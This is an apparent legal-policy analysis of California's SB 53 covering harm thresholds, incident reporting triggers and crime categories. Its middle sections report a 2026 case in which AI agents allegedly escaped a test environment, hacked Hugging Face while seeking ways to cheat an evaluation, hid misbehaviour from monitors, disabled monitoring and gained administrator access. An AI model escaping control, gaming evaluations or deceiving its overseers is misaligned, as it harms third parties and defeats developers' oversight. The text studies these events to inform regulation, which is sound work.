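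How a single-incident rule applies depends on whether an incident is an event, with a time and a place, or everything that follows from one cause. Courts have long faced this question in insurance disputes. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers fought over whether the two planes had caused one "occurrence" or two, with billions of dollars at stake. Juries found one occurrence for insurers whose policy wording grouped losses from a series of similar causes, and two for others whose wording left the term undefined.

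The history of SB 53 favours the narrower reading. The legislature deleted the words "scheme, or course of conduct" in the summer of 2025, so a developer can argue that it considered and rejected a broader way of grouping events. The broader reading is more plausible for a model that evades control, because the escape itself is the incident. If the model then killed people one by one over several months, a court could hold that all the deaths arose from that escape.

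The meaning of "incident" affects whether the definition covers the sector-wide failures that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned about. If an incident means an event, the definition can cover a sudden sector-wide failure but not a bug that causes a few deaths each week.

If deaths are grouped by cause, assessors must also decide when to stop counting. A popular model whose errors killed one person every two months would pass 50 deaths in less than nine years. Other industries fix a period. Aviation regulators set limits per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit AI companies because it matches their business cycle. However, an attacker may need several years to develop a biological weapon, which a one-year limit would miss. No counting period helps with slow harms that involve no incident.

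### Limits for one person and limits for many

Many safety regulators would catch both models because they use two limits. The individual limit caps the yearly chance that any one person dies, and the societal limit caps the chance that a single event kills a group.

Regulators often show societal limits on an F/N diagram, usually as a line that slopes downward. The horizontal axis shows the number of deaths N, and the vertical axis shows the frequency F of accidents that kill at least N people. For example, British regulators have used a criterion for major industrial sites of one accident in 5,000 years that could harm 50 or more people. If the allowed frequency falls in proportion to the number of people, the limit is once in 1,000 years for an accident that harms at least 10 people and once in 50,000 years for one that harms at least 500. Smaller accidents may happen more often, but they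 are still counted. On the same diagram, SB 53's threshold would be a vertical line just past 50, with everything to its left out of scope regardless of frequency.

Suppose Model B advises 20 million patients a year and its errors kill 2,000 of them. Each patient's chance of dying from an error is then one in 10,000. According to Koessler and colleagues, many regulators set the individual limit at one in a million a year, so Model B exceeds it a hundredfold, although it meets the British criterion for groups. Model A easily meets the individual limit if it has as many users, but its 1% yearly chance of killing 60 people at once is 50 times the group criterion.

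The comparison is a little unfair to Model B because regulators set these limits largely to protect people living near hazardous sites, whereas patients accept some risk in exchange for treatment. Model B might also save more people than it kills, which would be a good reason to allow it but would not do much to justify skipping the assessment.

California has adopted something like the societal limit without the individual one, while Britain has put more weight on individual risk. The Health and Safety Executive's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites where major accidents could happen, sets out both kinds of criteria but describes a policy of not enforcing reductions in purely societal risk. In the short term, the agency asks operators to take affordable measures voluntarily.

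### What deaths and dollars leave out

SB 53's thresholds count only people killed or seriously injured and dollars of property damage. If a group of officials used a frontier model to take permanent control of a country's government without injuring anyone or damaging property, the outcome would score zero, however long the regime lasted and however many people lost the right to vote or to a fair trial. Lowering the thresholds would not help, because they would still not count lost rights or captured institutions.

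A common unit such as expected deaths lets a company hold the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same limit and divide its safety budget sensibly between them. Koessler and colleagues suggested that regulators might start with harms that are easy to measure, such as deaths. They added that regulators should not neglect discrimination, disinformation or societal disruption, but would first have to develop suitable metrics for them.

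This was still unsettled two years later. Ziosi and colleagues describe a proposal to set thresholds for harms such as deception, discrimination and socioeconomic damage. They also describe work by others who see serious conceptual and practical obstacles to describing such harms in risk management terms. Some researchers want members of the public to help set the thresholds, for instance through panels.

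Some losses are left out even though they are easy to measure. SB 53 excludes losses in equity value, although stock exchanges publish share prices continuously. If an attack destroyed $900 million of a company's equipment and wiped $20 billion off its market value, only the $900 million would count, which is below the threshold. There are sound reasons for the exclusion. Share prices fall for many unrelated reasons, and if a factory burns down, adding the fall in its owner's shares to the cost of the building would count part of the loss twice. But the exclusion was still a decision about which losses matter, and so was the choice to measure harm in casualties and dollars, which counts a bloodless seizure of power as no harm at all.

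### Parfit's harmless torturers

The single-incident rule leaves out harms that are too small to count on their own, even when they add up to a serious harm. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued against similar reasoning in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), using the example of a thousand torturers who each have one victim attached to a machine. Each torturer turns the machine's switch a thousand times. No victim can feel the difference that a single turn makes, but by the end of the day every victim is in severe pain.

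The torturers then change their method. Each presses a button that turns all thousand switches once. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer has made anybody's pain perceptibly worse. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Under the first method each torturer acts wrongly, even though no single turn has an effect that the victim can feel.
2. The second method causes the same victims the same pain.
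3. Sharing out the turns in a different way does not make the torture permissible.
4. Under the second method, no torturer's own act makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse.
5. Therefore an act can be wrong because of the harm it does together with other acts, even if nobody can perceive its own effect.

Few critics defend the torturers, but some dispute why their acts are wrong. Shelly Kagan argued in 2011 that imperceptible steps cannot add up to agony, because at some step the victim must notice a change. Each torturer therefore risks causing a perceptible harm, and that expected harm makes the act wrong. Julia Nefsky replied that the boundary may be vague, so that no single step makes the difference. A risk assessor does not have to settle this, because on Kagan's account, too, a small contribution matters in proportion to its expected harm.

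T. M. Scanlon's objection to adding up small harms is more serious. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he imagines a technician receiving painful electric shocks in a television station. Rescuing the technician would interrupt a football match that millions of people are watching. Scanlon holds that the viewers' disappointment cannot justify leaving the technician there, however many viewers there are. This objection would apply to a harm definition that added up minor annoyances until they amounted to a catastrophe, but each of Model B's errors kills somebody.

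It is also hard to decide which acts to count together. Parfit chose the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. For Model B, that group may be a single developer, who is like a torturer using the first method. If so, the case for adding up the model's 2,000 deaths depends only on the first and least controversial premise. Parfit's full argument is needed when many companies each contribute a little.

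Parfit was writing about which acts are wrong. His argument doesn't prove that a statute should add up every small harm, and a legislature could accept all of it and still set a threshold for practical reasons.

### The case for thresholds

One practical reason for a minimum severity is to limit the work required of developers. People can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, so without a minimum its developer might have to study every way the model could contribute to a single injury. At the July hearing, which CalMatters also transcribed, the California Chamber of Commerce asked the legislature for "simplified and narrowed" definitions. Wiener told Dixon that SB 53 was for "really significant safety risks" and that other bills would address problems such as discrimination and deepfakes.

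This division of labour can work, but only for harms that some other legislator has noticed. For example, in October 2025 California enacted SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

Thresholds also direct effort toward the worst outcomes, which can account for most expected deaths even when they are very unlikely. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths a year, five times Model B's toll. This is a strong reason to make developers study pandemics, but not a reason to set the threshold at 50 deaths in particular, and OpenAI's framework uses a much higher figure.

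A defender of the single-incident rule could add that society can learn from repeated small accidents but may not get a second chance after a pandemic. Hospitals, medical regulators and courts would have many chances to notice Model B's errors and stop them. Koessler and colleagues argue that limits on AI developers may be especially warranted where a single event causes large-scale harm and no company further down the supply chain could answer for it. In Model B's case, the hospital or the firm that built the medical product could answer for the harm.

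This argument depends on somebody noticing the pattern. If Model B's 2,000 deaths were spread evenly over 500 hospitals, each hospital would have four a year, among patients who were already ill. The developer is better placed than any one hospital to add up the deaths, but SB 53 does not require it to.

The remaining argument for a numerical threshold is legal certainty. Courts can apply a number, and a company cannot decide after an assessment that the risk it found was acceptable all along. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company's framework 4% for how well it set a risk tolerance, partly because the framework left "severe harm" undefined. The paper recommended that the company state the maximum risk it would accept as a probability and a severity. But people can game a precise threshold, a weakness that Ziosi and colleagues note in classification schemes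 generally.

This argument supports having a numerical threshold, but it gives less support to the single-incident rule, because courts would have to decide what counts as an incident. A limit of 50 deaths a year from the same flaw would be just as definite. It would be harder to enforce, because someone would have to show that the model caused each death, which is much easier for 60 people killed in one explosion than for 2,000 patients who die in different hospitals.

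## Near misses and reporting rules that wait for injury

SB 53 also requires developers to report certain events, which it calls critical safety incidents, to the state. The legislature said in its findings that timely reports would inform public authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks". Near misses could supply much of that information because they show that serious harm could follow, even though they do little or no harm themselves. Yet most near misses fall outside the Act's reporting rules, including a cyberattack that OpenAI's models carried out on another company during testing in July 2026.

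### The four triggers

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the Act, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, modifies or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
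- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The reporting triggers for model weights and for loss of control expressly require death or bodily injury. The trigger for a materialised risk requires harm that passes the Act's casualty or financial threshold. Only the deception trigger can apply before any harm occurs.

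A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The shorter deadline, like the longer one, applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. Suppose a developer learns that a thief has copied its model's weights and plans to use them in an attack next week. Because the theft has not yet injured anyone, it is not a critical safety incident, and neither deadline applies.

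The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection seems to have expected the reporting rule to cover more. In its September 2025 analysis, it gave the discovery that a model had helped develop a bioweapon as an example of an incident developers would have to report to law enforcement immediately. But if nobody had released the weapon, none of the four triggers seems to apply.

### How the injury condition got into SB 53

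As it stood in July 2025, the bill would have covered the stolen weights. According to that month's analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, any unauthorised access to a model's weights counted, whether or not it led to injury. Loss of control counted if it caused death, bodily injury or "damage to rights in money or property". Deception counted even if it did not show increased catastrophic risk.

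The San Francisco Public Press reported that a September 5 amendment limited the weights trigger to events that resulted in injury or death. The version the Assembly considered that month had also dropped property damage from the loss-of-control trigger and required materially increased risk for the deception trigger. The committee listed the narrower incident categories among the changes lawmakers had made to address opposition. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a forum post summarising the Act after Governor Newsom signed it, also attributed the injury condition to the late amendments.

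Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the Public Press that the theft of a model's weights matters even before anyone uses the stolen model, because someone with full control of the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, said theft of weights should be "a huge, huge red flag" because it makes the entire model insecure.

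There was a reasonable case for some limit, since the July wording would have covered an engineer who opened a file of weights without the right permission and closed it again. But injury is a poor test of how serious a theft is. A thief may wait months before using a model, and if an attack follows, investigators may never establish that it involved the stolen copy. A warning is also much less useful after an attack.

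### New York's test of increased risk

New York's legislature originally chose a test based on risk. Under the text it passed in June 2025, a developer had to report any known critical harm, and also certain events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a law firm's summary, lists four kinds of event:

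- a frontier model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request;
- theft, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of a frontier model.

None of these required an injury. A spokesperson for the bill's Senate sponsor told the Public Press that the definition could include "events that haven't yet led to harm".

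Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, with agreed amendments that brought it closer to California's law (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). The replacement text that the New York State Senate published in 2026 repeats California's four triggers word for word. New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours, which starts once the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that an incident has occurred. New York officials should therefore hear about incidents sooner than California's, but developers have to report only the same narrow set of incidents.

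Hunton noted that the June text would take effect 90 days after the governor signed it. If Hochul had signed it unchanged in December, New York's broader trigger would have been in force by mid-March 2026, four months before OpenAI's models broke out.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The California Attorney General's Office later filed a *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI, which describes an attack that lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents. The models were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its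 own cybersecurity incidents*).

OpenAI itself announced the incident on July 21. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

That is clearly right for three of the triggers. The complaint's opening account describes agents attacking another company's systems but mentions no theft of OpenAI's weights and no injuries, so neither part of the weights trigger is met. The incident resembled a catastrophic risk in kind, since the models evaded control and carried out a cyberattack without human direction. But no reported harm came near 50 casualties or $1 billion, so no catastrophic risk had materialised. OpenAI lost control of its models, which meets half of the third trigger, but this caused no death or bodily injury. Under the July 2025 wording, the cost of investigating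 and repairing the breach might have met the other half.

The deception trigger is harder to rule out. The models got past OpenAI's controls, but the Act requires "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer", and a model can exploit a flaw in a control without deceiving anyone. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior" (quoted in Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That passage is about OpenAI's models in general, so the state would need detailed records to show that the agents did this in July, and OpenAI holds most of those records.

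The exception for evaluations would probably not have helped OpenAI, because it covers only evaluations designed to elicit this kind of deception. An ordinary test of a model's hacking ability, for example, would not qualify.

The last requirement is that the behaviour demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. An attack on a company by hundreds of agents acting on their own is fairly strong evidence that a later attack could do much more damage. But the Act does not say what to measure the increase against, and a developer could argue that a billion-dollar loss from one incident was still remote. If OpenAI's records showed agents hiding their activity from its monitors, the trigger could well have applied. Without such evidence, the state's conclusion is a sensible reading of the Act.

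A later discovery fits the deception trigger better. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The evaluation exception would not apply to ordinary internal use, but the state would still have to show deception and a material increase in risk. Outsiders cannot use a public records request to find out whether OpenAI reported this to the state, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law.

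Even a broad trigger would not have produced an early warning in July, because the 15-day period starts when a developer discovers an incident. The complaint says OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the escape in the preceding weeks. A reporting rule depends on the developer's monitoring, which OpenAI next proposed to regulate.

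### OpenAI's proposed amendment

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. On August 21, OpenAI, which was also rewriting its own safety framework, asked California to amend SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development.

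OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" makes this broader than most of SB 53's triggers, because no harm has to occur. But the conduct must meet both parts of the test, and the target must be a third party. Deleting a hospital's records without exposing any of them might not qualify. An attack on the developer's own systems would not qualify, although the complaint says that OpenAI's experimental agents also gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. OpenAI's separate request for stronger internal security addresses that danger, but through a duty to secure systems rather than a duty to look for incidents.

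The proposal would have covered the kind of incident that had just embarrassed OpenAI and not much else. Several other wordings would probably have covered it too:

| Rule | What can count without any injury | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Unauthorised access to weights; loss of control that damages property; deception of the developer | Probably covered |
| SB 53 as enacted, and New York from 2027 | More than $1 billion in damage from a catastrophic risk; deception that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Not covered, according to California |
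| RAISE Act, 2025 text | Listed events that give demonstrable evidence of increased risk of critical harm | Probably covered |
| OpenAI's proposal | Conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information | Covered |

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new request might partly serve to hold back competitors, since a large company can absorb costs that smaller ones cannot. OpenAI said that its stronger safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Cost is a fair objection to mandatory monitoring, which needs staff and computing power, but a much weaker objection to a duty to report what a developer already knows.

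The request also came late in the year. California's legislature had to pass most bills by August 31, ten days after OpenAI's post, and its next regular session opens on December 7, 2026. On November 10, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, called SB 53 a critical first step but still listed incident reporting among the things California needed to improve. It argued that the state would have to ensure that the government receives "sufficient information on serious incidents". Senator Wiener told Pho that Newsom had made a mistake in choosing the narrower law over SB 1047, which would have made developers report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

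Like the definition of catastrophic risk, the triggers fall outside the Department of Technology's annual review.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. Bonta opened an investigation that month and had served a subpoena by early October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

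Bonta sued on November 16. The complaint's title page cites two general laws and does not mention SB 53. Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public authorities act against a public nuisance. SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful practice under section 17200.

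The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and misled the public about its safeguards. Neither claim requires a minimum number of deaths or injuries. Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up the profits from that conduct. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since July.

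The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

### How aviation collects near misses

Aircraft operators in the United States must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately of certain serious incidents, such as an in-flight fire or a flight control failure, even if no one is injured.

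Pilots and other staff can also report smaller problems voluntarily, through a system set up after a plane crash. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Dulles airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood what an approach clearance allowed. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for passing the warning to other airlines.

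The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to fill that gap. NASA runs it, so reports do not go straight to the regulator, and staff remove names before sharing what they learn. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. A rule that covered only events causing death or injury would have excluded the report about the United flight, the one report that might have saved Flight 514.

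Near misses are also useful in bulk. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI lost control of its agents exactly 80 times, and that each time there was an independent 1-in-300 chance that somebody would be injured. The chance that none of the 80 events injured anyone is

(299/300)⁸⁰ ≈ 0.77.

Under a rule that requires reports only after an injury, a regulator would then have a 77% chance of receiving none. Without reports, it could not tell a company with 80 escapes from a company with none. If it knew about all 80 and none had injured anyone, it could conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of injury per escape was below about 4%. That limit is loose, but it gives the regulator good reason to want fewer escapes.

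Aviation is an imperfect comparison. Thousands of crews fly the same approaches in similar aircraft, so learning about one crew's mistake can help others avoid it, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months and a new model may fail differently. But OpenAI's defence, that all the major labs face this problem, is a good argument for sharing information about it.

### Voluntary disclosure and general law

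Supporters of the existing triggers can point out that the public learned about the Hugging Face attack anyway. OpenAI disclosed it even though SB 53 did not require it to, and the attorney general investigated and sued under laws without casualty thresholds. On this view, SB 53 can be limited to the worst events because other laws and public pressure deal with the rest.

This is a good argument about incidents with an outside victim. Hugging Face already knew about the attack, so OpenAI would have struggled to keep it quiet. But a developer faces no such pressure when an escape affects only its own systems. The figure of more than 80 losses of control, for instance, came from OpenAI's answers to Attorney General Bonta, who might have had no reason to ask if Hugging Face had not been attacked.

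General law is also slow. Bonta sued almost four months after OpenAI's announcement, while SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report. A lawsuit can punish a company and change its behaviour, but other developers need a warning while they are still running similar tests.

The lawsuit may also make companies less willing to disclose incidents, because part of the state's case relies on OpenAI's own published findings about its agents. In aviation, people who report mistakes get some protection from penalties. SB 53 keeps reports confidential but does not offer comparable immunity, so a company that reports voluntarily takes a legal risk for little benefit. Mandatory reporting would at least put every developer in the same position.

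SB 53 provides two other routes, but neither is a good substitute. First, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default, but these summaries need not list individual incidents. Second, members of the public can report critical safety incidents, so Hugging Face could have tried to file a report. But a report must explain why the event meets the Act's definition, and officials do not have to review it.

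### Would broader triggers produce too many reports?

A broad rule could produce so many trivial reports that serious warnings are missed. If a developer's agents carried out a million tasks a day and tried to hide something from a monitor in one of every 10,000, the July 2025 wording of the deception trigger could have required 100 reports a day. New York's first category, a model acting other than at a user's request, could cover an agent that merely misunderstood an instruction. *Trust but Verify* treats the triage of incident information as one of the main choices California faces.

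On the numbers available, the state would receive far fewer reports of losses of control than NASA's aviation staff handle. The Public Press counted five companies that SB 53 covered in 2025. If each had 80 losses of control to report, the state would receive 400 reports, which might still strain a small office.

Legislators can also filter reports without waiting for an injury. New York's original text required demonstrable evidence of increased risk. A rule based on the hazard, meaning the failure that could have caused harm, could require reports when a model leaves its test environment or reaches another company's systems. New York's test would require more judgement from developers than an injury condition, which is easy to apply, and two companies might reach different conclusions about the same event. But California already accepted that difficulty when it made the deception trigger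 depend on "materially increased catastrophic risk".

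## Crime categories, intent and accidents

SB 53's item on crimes covers what a model does without supervision if the same conduct by a human would be murder, assault, extortion or theft. Each of these crimes requires a guilty state of mind, so the item contains an intent requirement and does not cover an AI system that kills hundreds of people by mistake.

### How criminal law grades states of mind

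Criminal law treats the same death differently depending on what the person who caused it wanted, knew or overlooked. American lawyers often use four grades, which appear in UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code*, an online selection from a model statute that the American Law Institute wrote for state legislatures. Suppose a grid operator cuts power to a district during a heatwave and a resident dies:

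- The operator acted purposely if the aim was to kill.
- The operator acted knowingly if it was practically certain that someone would die and the operator was aware of this, even without wanting it.
- The operator acted recklessly by consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk of death.
- The operator acted negligently by failing to notice such a risk when they should have.

Recklessness and negligence also require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. An operator who cuts off one district to save the whole grid from collapse may have taken a justifiable risk, which is neither reckless nor negligent.

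California has not adopted the Code and uses older terms. According to the state's model jury instructions (Judicial Council of California, 2025), murder requires "malice aforethought", which does not always mean an intention to kill. Malice is express if the killer intended to kill. It is implied if the killer deliberately did something that was highly likely to cause death, knew that it endangered human life and consciously disregarded the danger.

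Involuntary manslaughter has a lower standard. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 581. Involuntary Manslaughter* (2025), prosecutors must prove criminal negligence, also known as gross negligence. A person is criminally negligent if they create a high risk of death or great bodily injury and a reasonable person would have known of that risk. "Ordinary carelessness, inattention, or mistake in judgment" is not enough. Defendants can be guilty even if they didn't notice the danger, because the test is what a reasonable person would have known.

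### What "if committed by a human" could mean

Nobody has settled whether AI systems have mental states, so it is unclear how a model's conduct could amount to murder. SB 53 requires a comparison with a hypothetical human but does not specify what that human knows or wants.

If a court looked only at the outward act, it could not tell an accidental killing from a murder when both involve exactly the same movements. A court could instead require the model itself to have a guilty mind. The Model Penal Code offers some support for this, because it defines "conduct" to include the "accompanying state of mind", although the Code does not govern a California statute. But if models have no minds, the crime item would cover only cyberattacks under this reading, and courts usually avoid interpretations that make part of a statute pointless.

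The most workable way to judge an AI agent's intent is to consider what a jury would infer about a human who had the same information and did the same things. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) argues that developers should design AI agents to obey the law. It quotes a definition of "AI crimes" that compares the agent with humans who have "the appropriate mens rea" (guilty mind). The definition also requires the agent to have acted intentionally, so it would not cover an honest error.

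Courts already infer intent from behaviour, and they convict corporations, which have no minds. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) conclude that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility and does not depend on what a mind is. They also tested whether AI agents behave in ways from which courts would infer purpose. In 50 trials, an agent had to build a working web server while the researchers introduced failures such as missing software and corrupted settings. The agent kept changing its methods but never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. In a second experiment, two agents negotiating a software licence used deception to get better terms.

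These results make it reasonable to apply the crime item to a model that keeps finding new ways to take money by deception. They provide little evidence about murder, since the tasks were programming and bargaining. They also don't help with accidents, because persistence is evidence of what a system is pursuing, and an honest error produces a result it was not pursuing.

### Risky agents without intentions

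Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, assume that current AI programs lack human-like intentions. They worry that people could use AI to escape liability that depends on intention. They suggest that the law could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The law could also hold the people who design and use the program to an objective standard, such as reasonable care, even where a human doing the same thing would be liable only for recklessness or intent.

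Ayres and Balkin's argument depends on why the law considers states of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about online threats, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that the speaker had some awareness of how threatening the words were, because people might otherwise avoid lawful speech for fear of prosecution. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason for requiring awareness does not apply to today's AI programs, which have no liberty to protect and do not censor themselves out of fear.

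Fear of prison or heavy damages could deter developers from releasing useful products. A duty to assess a risk would deter them much less.

SB 53 does not contain the presumption, and a court would probably not add it to a crime as well established as murder. If California did adopt it, many accidents would fall within the crime item, because accidental deaths are often foreseeable.

Gervais and Nay reject holding an AI system criminally guilty, because punishment requires someone who can be blamed. They would look instead at the people who chose to deploy it. Releasing a powerful system into a dangerous setting without adequate safeguards may be reckless, even if nobody foresaw the particular harm. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts can also treat someone who deliberately avoided learning a fact as having known it. A prosecutor could therefore treat a developer's failure to run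 a test as evidence of guilt, even if SB 53 did not require the test.

This approach would not make SB 53 cover accidents, because the crime item concerns the model's conduct. A developer who recklessly supplied a model to control a power grid might have committed a crime, but the model's unintentional error would still not resemble murder.

### The blackout case

Suppose a frontier model dispatches power for a region, deciding minute by minute which plants run and how much electricity each line carries. On the hottest evening of the year, it underestimates demand because of a faulty weather forecast, a mistake a careful human could also have made. Two transmission lines overload and disconnect automatically, and their load shifts to the remaining lines, which then disconnect too. The region has no power for two days, and 200 people die, mostly from heat or because their medical equipment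 stops working.

The death toll is four times SB 53's threshold. The blackout is a single incident on any ordinary reading, and the model contributed materially to it. Assume that the developer could have foreseen the danger and that no human was supervising the model. Whether the blackout counts then depends on what the model did:

| SB 53 item | The model's conduct |
|---|---|
| Weapon | It did not help anyone create or release a weapon |
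| Cyberattack | It used only the controls it had permission to use |
| Murder | It had no aim to kill and did not consciously disregard a danger to life |
| Assault | It did not deliberately use force against anyone |
| Extortion or theft | It did not take or demand anything |
| Evading control | It followed its instructions and would have obeyed an order to stop |

The blackout meets none of the items, so SB 53 does not require the developer to assess the risk of it.

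In its findings, California mentioned catastrophic risks from "malfunctions" as well as malicious uses, and gave loss of control as an example. A developer could have more difficulty with the item on evading control if the grid's operators had tried to override the model and it had kept restoring its own settings. A court could well call that evasion. In the case as described, nobody tried to stop the model before the lines disconnected.

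Manslaughter is not on SB 53's list of crimes. The vetoed SB 1047, as quoted in *Guide to SB 1047*, covered any Penal Code crime that requires "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence", which includes involuntary manslaughter. New York's 2025 text had a similar clause. The table compares the two California bills, assuming that the model acted alone.

| What a jury would infer about a human dispatcher | Homicide crime in California | SB 53's crime item | SB 1047's crime clause |
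|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake or ordinary carelessness | None | Not covered | Not covered |
| Criminal negligence | Involuntary manslaughter | Not covered | Covered |
| Conscious disregard of a high probability of death | Murder with implied malice | Covered | Covered |
| Intent to kill | Murder with express malice | Covered | Covered |

The older crime clause would not have covered the blackout either, because the model made an honest mistake. Only SB 1047's residual category might have covered it. The older clause would have applied if the model had been grossly careless, for example by ignoring repeated warnings that the lines were overloading.

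Gross negligence is also the easiest of these standards to apply to a machine, because a jury can decide what a reasonable person would have known without deciding whether the model knew anything. But California's list includes murder, which requires awareness of danger, and omits manslaughter, which can rest on gross negligence.

Comparing AI systems with a careful human is also problematic because they can fail in ways that people do not. A model might run a power grid more safely on average than human dispatchers but, once in ten years, make a mistake that would look grossly careless in a person. A clause based on gross negligence would cover that mistake but might not cover the more human-looking mistakes of a less reliable model. For a risk assessment, the probability and size of a blackout matter more than how human the mistake looks.

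The distinction between murder and manslaughter matters in practice. In 2020, the power company PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over the 2018 Camp Fire, which started when a worn hook failed on a transmission tower. A grand jury found that the company had repeatedly ignored warnings, according to KQED's *As PG&E Pleads Guilty to 84 Deaths in Camp Fire*. In 2007, an engineer asked for $800,000 to replace part of the line. Managers allocated $200,000, but the company cancelled the work in 2009. PG&E agreed to a fine of up to $3.5 million, and no individual went to prison.

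Suppose an unsupervised frontier model had managed PG&E's maintenance before the Camp Fire and neglected the line in the same way. The deaths would have exceeded SB 53's threshold, and the conduct would have been a felony if a human had committed it. But the conduct would not have met the law's crime item unless a jury could infer the awareness needed for murder.

### Accidents in which nothing fails

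Crime categories direct attention to a wrongdoer, but researchers who study accidents often find none. The sociologist Charles Perrow examined nuclear plants, chemical works and other hazardous systems in *Normal Accidents* (1984) and identified two features that make a system prone to disaster. One is interactive complexity, which means parts affect each other in ways designers and operators do not expect. The other is tight coupling, which means one event leads to the next too quickly for anybody to intervene.

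When a system has both features, several small failures can combine into a large one. PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary on a US patient safety website, notes that on this theory a major accident becomes more likely over time, despite any efforts to improve safety. Extra safeguards can increase the risk because they add complexity. Perrow's publisher gives the example of Chernobyl, where a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

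Power grids are tightly coupled because supply has to match demand at every moment and an overload can spread within seconds. Giving an AI model control of dispatch could add complexity, since operators of other equipment may not know how the model will respond to that equipment.

The engineer Nancy Leveson goes further than Perrow, arguing that an accident can happen even if every part does exactly what its designers specified. The trade magazine Control quotes her as saying that accidents increasingly occur "even though nothing failed". NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, is a well-known example. Investigators concluded that its legs had probably produced a brief signal as they unfolded, which was normal, and that the software read the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. More reliable sensors or engines would not have saved the lander. *System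 safety* (2018), a blog post on Leveson's work, quotes her conclusion that safety is a control problem, and that treating it as a reliability problem misses these accidents.

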